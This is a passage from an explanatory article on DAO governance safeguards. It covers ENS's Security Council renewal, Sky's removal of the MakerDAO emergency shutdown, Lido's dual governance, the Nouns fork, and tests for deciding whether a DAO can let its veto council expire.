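The renewal passed off-chain but lost the binding vote, which ended in early July, by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million, according to ENS DAO's voting page. The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal* estimates that co-founder Nick Johnson (nick.eth) controlled 3.26 million votes, about half of all delegated ENS. Without his votes, the renewal would have passed with about 600,000 against. Johnson said he supported a renewal but not with the proposed members.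 One of them, Brantly Millegan, had said he would prepare a veto of a plan to give the ENS Foundation control of the treasury.

Renewal by vote weakens the ENS council against the attacker it was created to stop, because someone who had bought a majority could vote against renewal and wait for the veto to expire. In the forum thread *Renewal of the Security Council*, one participant called the council "pretty toothless" because the largest holder could remove it. Another replied that the end date kept the council from blocking proposals indefinitely. Both concerns are valid, but ENS was right to include an end date, since the council could otherwise have cancelled every attempt to abolish it.

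katherine.eth posted a plan for a new council within hours of the failed vote, and the final vote on it opened on July 13. According to The Defiant, one delegate complained that the proposal hadn't even been on the forum for 12 hours first. Voting closed on July 20. With the two-day timelock, the new council could take over no earlier than July 22, two days before anyone could remove the old council's veto. If the vote had missed its quorum, ENS would not have had time for another.

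The proposal passed, so ENS replaced its council without a planned gap in protection. The new term runs until July 16, 2028. ENS DAO's *Establishing a new Security Council* (2026) says anyone can then remove the council's power unless voters have already extended it.

ENS notes that the handover proposal left out the first council multisig's separate powers to disable parts of the domain registration system. Those powers had no end date, so the old signers would keep them until voters revoked them. Before a council's term ends, a DAO should list every permission its multisig holds, including any that voters added later.

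The Foundation plan later passed by 1.27 million votes to 480,690. The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation* reports that co-founder Alex Van de Sande (avsa.eth) voted no, arguing that the DAO would no longer be in the chain of control over its endowment. Van de Sande sits on the new council, which can cancel a large transfer to an account the DAO doesn't control. The new grounds for cancelling are clearer than the old ones, but people can still disagree about whether they apply.

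### Sky retires MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

MakerDAO, now called Sky, let holders of its voting token, MKR, shut down the system by depositing their tokens in a contract. Once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* lists malicious governance and critical bugs among the reasons for a shutdown.

Sky retired the shutdown in stages. In September 2024, it left the shutdown without authority over a group of new contracts (Sky, 2024). In May 2025, a vote disabled the shutdown by setting the MKR threshold for triggering it to infinity (Sky, 2025).

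The same vote launched a new voting contract that used the SKY token instead of MKR. This suggests a practical reason for removing the shutdown, since a safeguard that counted MKR would have become harder to trigger as holders converted their tokens. A shutdown is also a drastic way to stop one bad proposal. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* did not cover the economic effects of the removal, so it is not evidence that Sky was safer without the shutdown.

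Sky also has a tool called Protego that can cancel particular decisions during the delay before execution. ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit* describes a second mode for extreme cases. If token holders elect the Protego contract as the winning proposal, anyone can cancel any scheduled decision.

Protego is much less disruptive than a shutdown, which a minority with enough MKR could trigger against a hostile majority. But opponents can elect Protego only if they outvote the attacker before the delay ends. Protego is therefore useful when voters have made a mistake or were not paying attention, but it can't stop someone who controls most of the votes.

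### Lido lets depositors delay a decision and leave

A minority that can't block a decision may still be able to withdraw its money before the decision takes effect. Lido's dual governance, which took effect in mid-2025, gives its depositors this protection. They hold stETH, a token that represents their staked ETH, while holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on proposals. LDO holders could therefore approve a change that harms depositors who have no vote.

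The process works as follows:

1. LDO holders approve a proposal, which waits a few days before it can execute.
2. Depositors who object lock their stETH in an escrow contract. Nothing changes until they have locked 1% of all stETH.
3. At 1%, the delay becomes five days, and it grows as more people join. If R is the percentage locked, between 1 and 10, the delay in days is

   D = 5 + 40 × (R − 1) / 9.

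When 4% of stETH is locked, the delay is about 18 days, and at 10% it reaches its maximum of 45. During the delay, LDO holders can cancel the proposal, and depositors who are satisfied can take back their stETH. If more than 10% is still locked after 45 days, a "rage quit" begins. Lido converts the locked stETH back into ETH, and no proposal can execute until that process is complete.

Depositors can delay a proposal without proving that it is malicious or getting a council to agree, but they can't reject it permanently. If opponents lock 9% and no more join, the proposal can go ahead after about 41 days, although anyone who disliked it has had time to withdraw in the usual way.

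The thresholds are high in absolute terms. With 9 million ETH on deposit, roughly the level at launch, opponents would need 90,000 ETH to extend the delay and 900,000 to force a rage quit. They would only lock up this money, not spend it, so one very rich depositor could delay good proposals at little cost. Ordinary depositors would have to coordinate, and those who had lent out their stETH or pledged it as collateral would first have to get it back.

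Dual governance can't stop a thief who exploits a bug, because the thief doesn't need a proposal. It could even delay the repair, which is one reason to keep an emergency pause like GateSeal. Depositors also have little reason to act if a proposal harms only LDO holders, for example by wasting the DAO's money. Lido still needs a trusted committee to step in if a rage quit gets stuck. The mechanism is too new for its record to show how well depositors would coordinate against a harmful proposal.

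### Nouns lets members leave with part of the treasury

Nouns is a DAO that auctions digital artworks, also called Nouns, and puts the proceeds in a shared treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. In 2023 the DAO added a way for members who disagreed with the majority to split off and take their share of the money:

1. Dissenting members place their Nouns in escrow. They can take them back until the split begins.
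2. Once the escrow holds more than 20% of the Nouns, anyone can start the fork.
3. Other members have seven days to join. The original DAO can't execute any proposals during this period.
4. A new DAO receives a proportional share of the treasury, and its members receive matching tokens.
5. Members can stay in the new DAO or quit and collect their share.

The fork makes buying a majority less profitable. Suppose an attacker buys a fraction a of the tokens for exactly their share of a treasury worth T, intending to vote the whole treasury to themselves. If a fraction x of the other members leave in time, the attacker's profit is

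T × (1 − a) × (1 − x).

With a $100 million treasury at stake, an attacker who holds 51% of the tokens makes $49 million if no other members leave and $9.8 million if 80% of them do. But with a 20% threshold, nobody can leave until about 41% of the other members have put their tokens in escrow, so a small group that notices the danger can't leave on its own.

Members first used the fork in September 2023, when holders of 472 of the 844 Nouns (56%) left with about $27 million. Nouns had been selling for less than their share of the treasury, so traders could buy them, join the fork and quit at a profit. Many of those who left were not escaping a particular bad proposal.

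The fork worked as designed, but it cost the original DAO more than half its treasury. This kind of exit right pushes a DAO towards paying out its money whenever its tokens trade for less than their share of its assets. That may be fair to holders who think the DAO is wasting the money, but it makes long-term projects hard to fund.

A fork also can't undo a theft, and it doesn't protect members who miss the deadline. It works best for a treasury of ETH and other assets that are easy to divide. A company's software or a lending service's outstanding loans would be much harder to split.

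### Tests for ending a veto

A DAO that wants to end its veto should first check that an attack would cost more than the attacker could gain. Since this can change within months, the DAO could require the cost to stay at least twice the potential gain for a year.

It should also look at who votes, not just how many votes are cast. ENS's failed renewal drew about 5 million votes, five times the quorum, but Johnson cast 3.26 million of them, or roughly 65%. One simple check is to recount the last ten votes without the largest voter. If the results often change, the DAO depends heavily on that person's judgement and on the security of their keys.

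The delay must also be long enough for people to notice a bad decision and leave. If they need one day to notice and five to withdraw, a two-day timelock is too short. The calculation should assume that many people leave at once. A lending service that has lent out 80% of its deposits can immediately repay only 20%, however long its timelock is, and the remaining depositors must wait for borrowers to repay or new deposits to arrive.

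A quiet record is weaker evidence than it looks. If attacks arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

e^(−λt).

If attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. Two years without an attack therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1.5 attacks a year. A DAO would need 60 years without an attack to show in the same way that the rate is below one every 20 years. The veto may also have deterred attackers during the period observed.

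A DAO can learn more from near misses, such as suspicious proposals that voters defeated, attacks that other safeguards stopped, and mistakes that proposers corrected. It should count these and ask whether each would have failed without a veto holder. Even one recent theft that only the council could have stopped is a good reason to keep the power.

If the DAO passes these tests, it should run the replacement alongside the veto for several months before letting the veto expire. Restoring an expired veto takes a vote, which may finish too late, as at Compound in July 2024. If the DAO fails a test, it can renew the veto for a year or two and name the weakness it intends to fix. It should hold the renewal vote at least three months before the veto's end date, so that there is time for another vote if the first fails.
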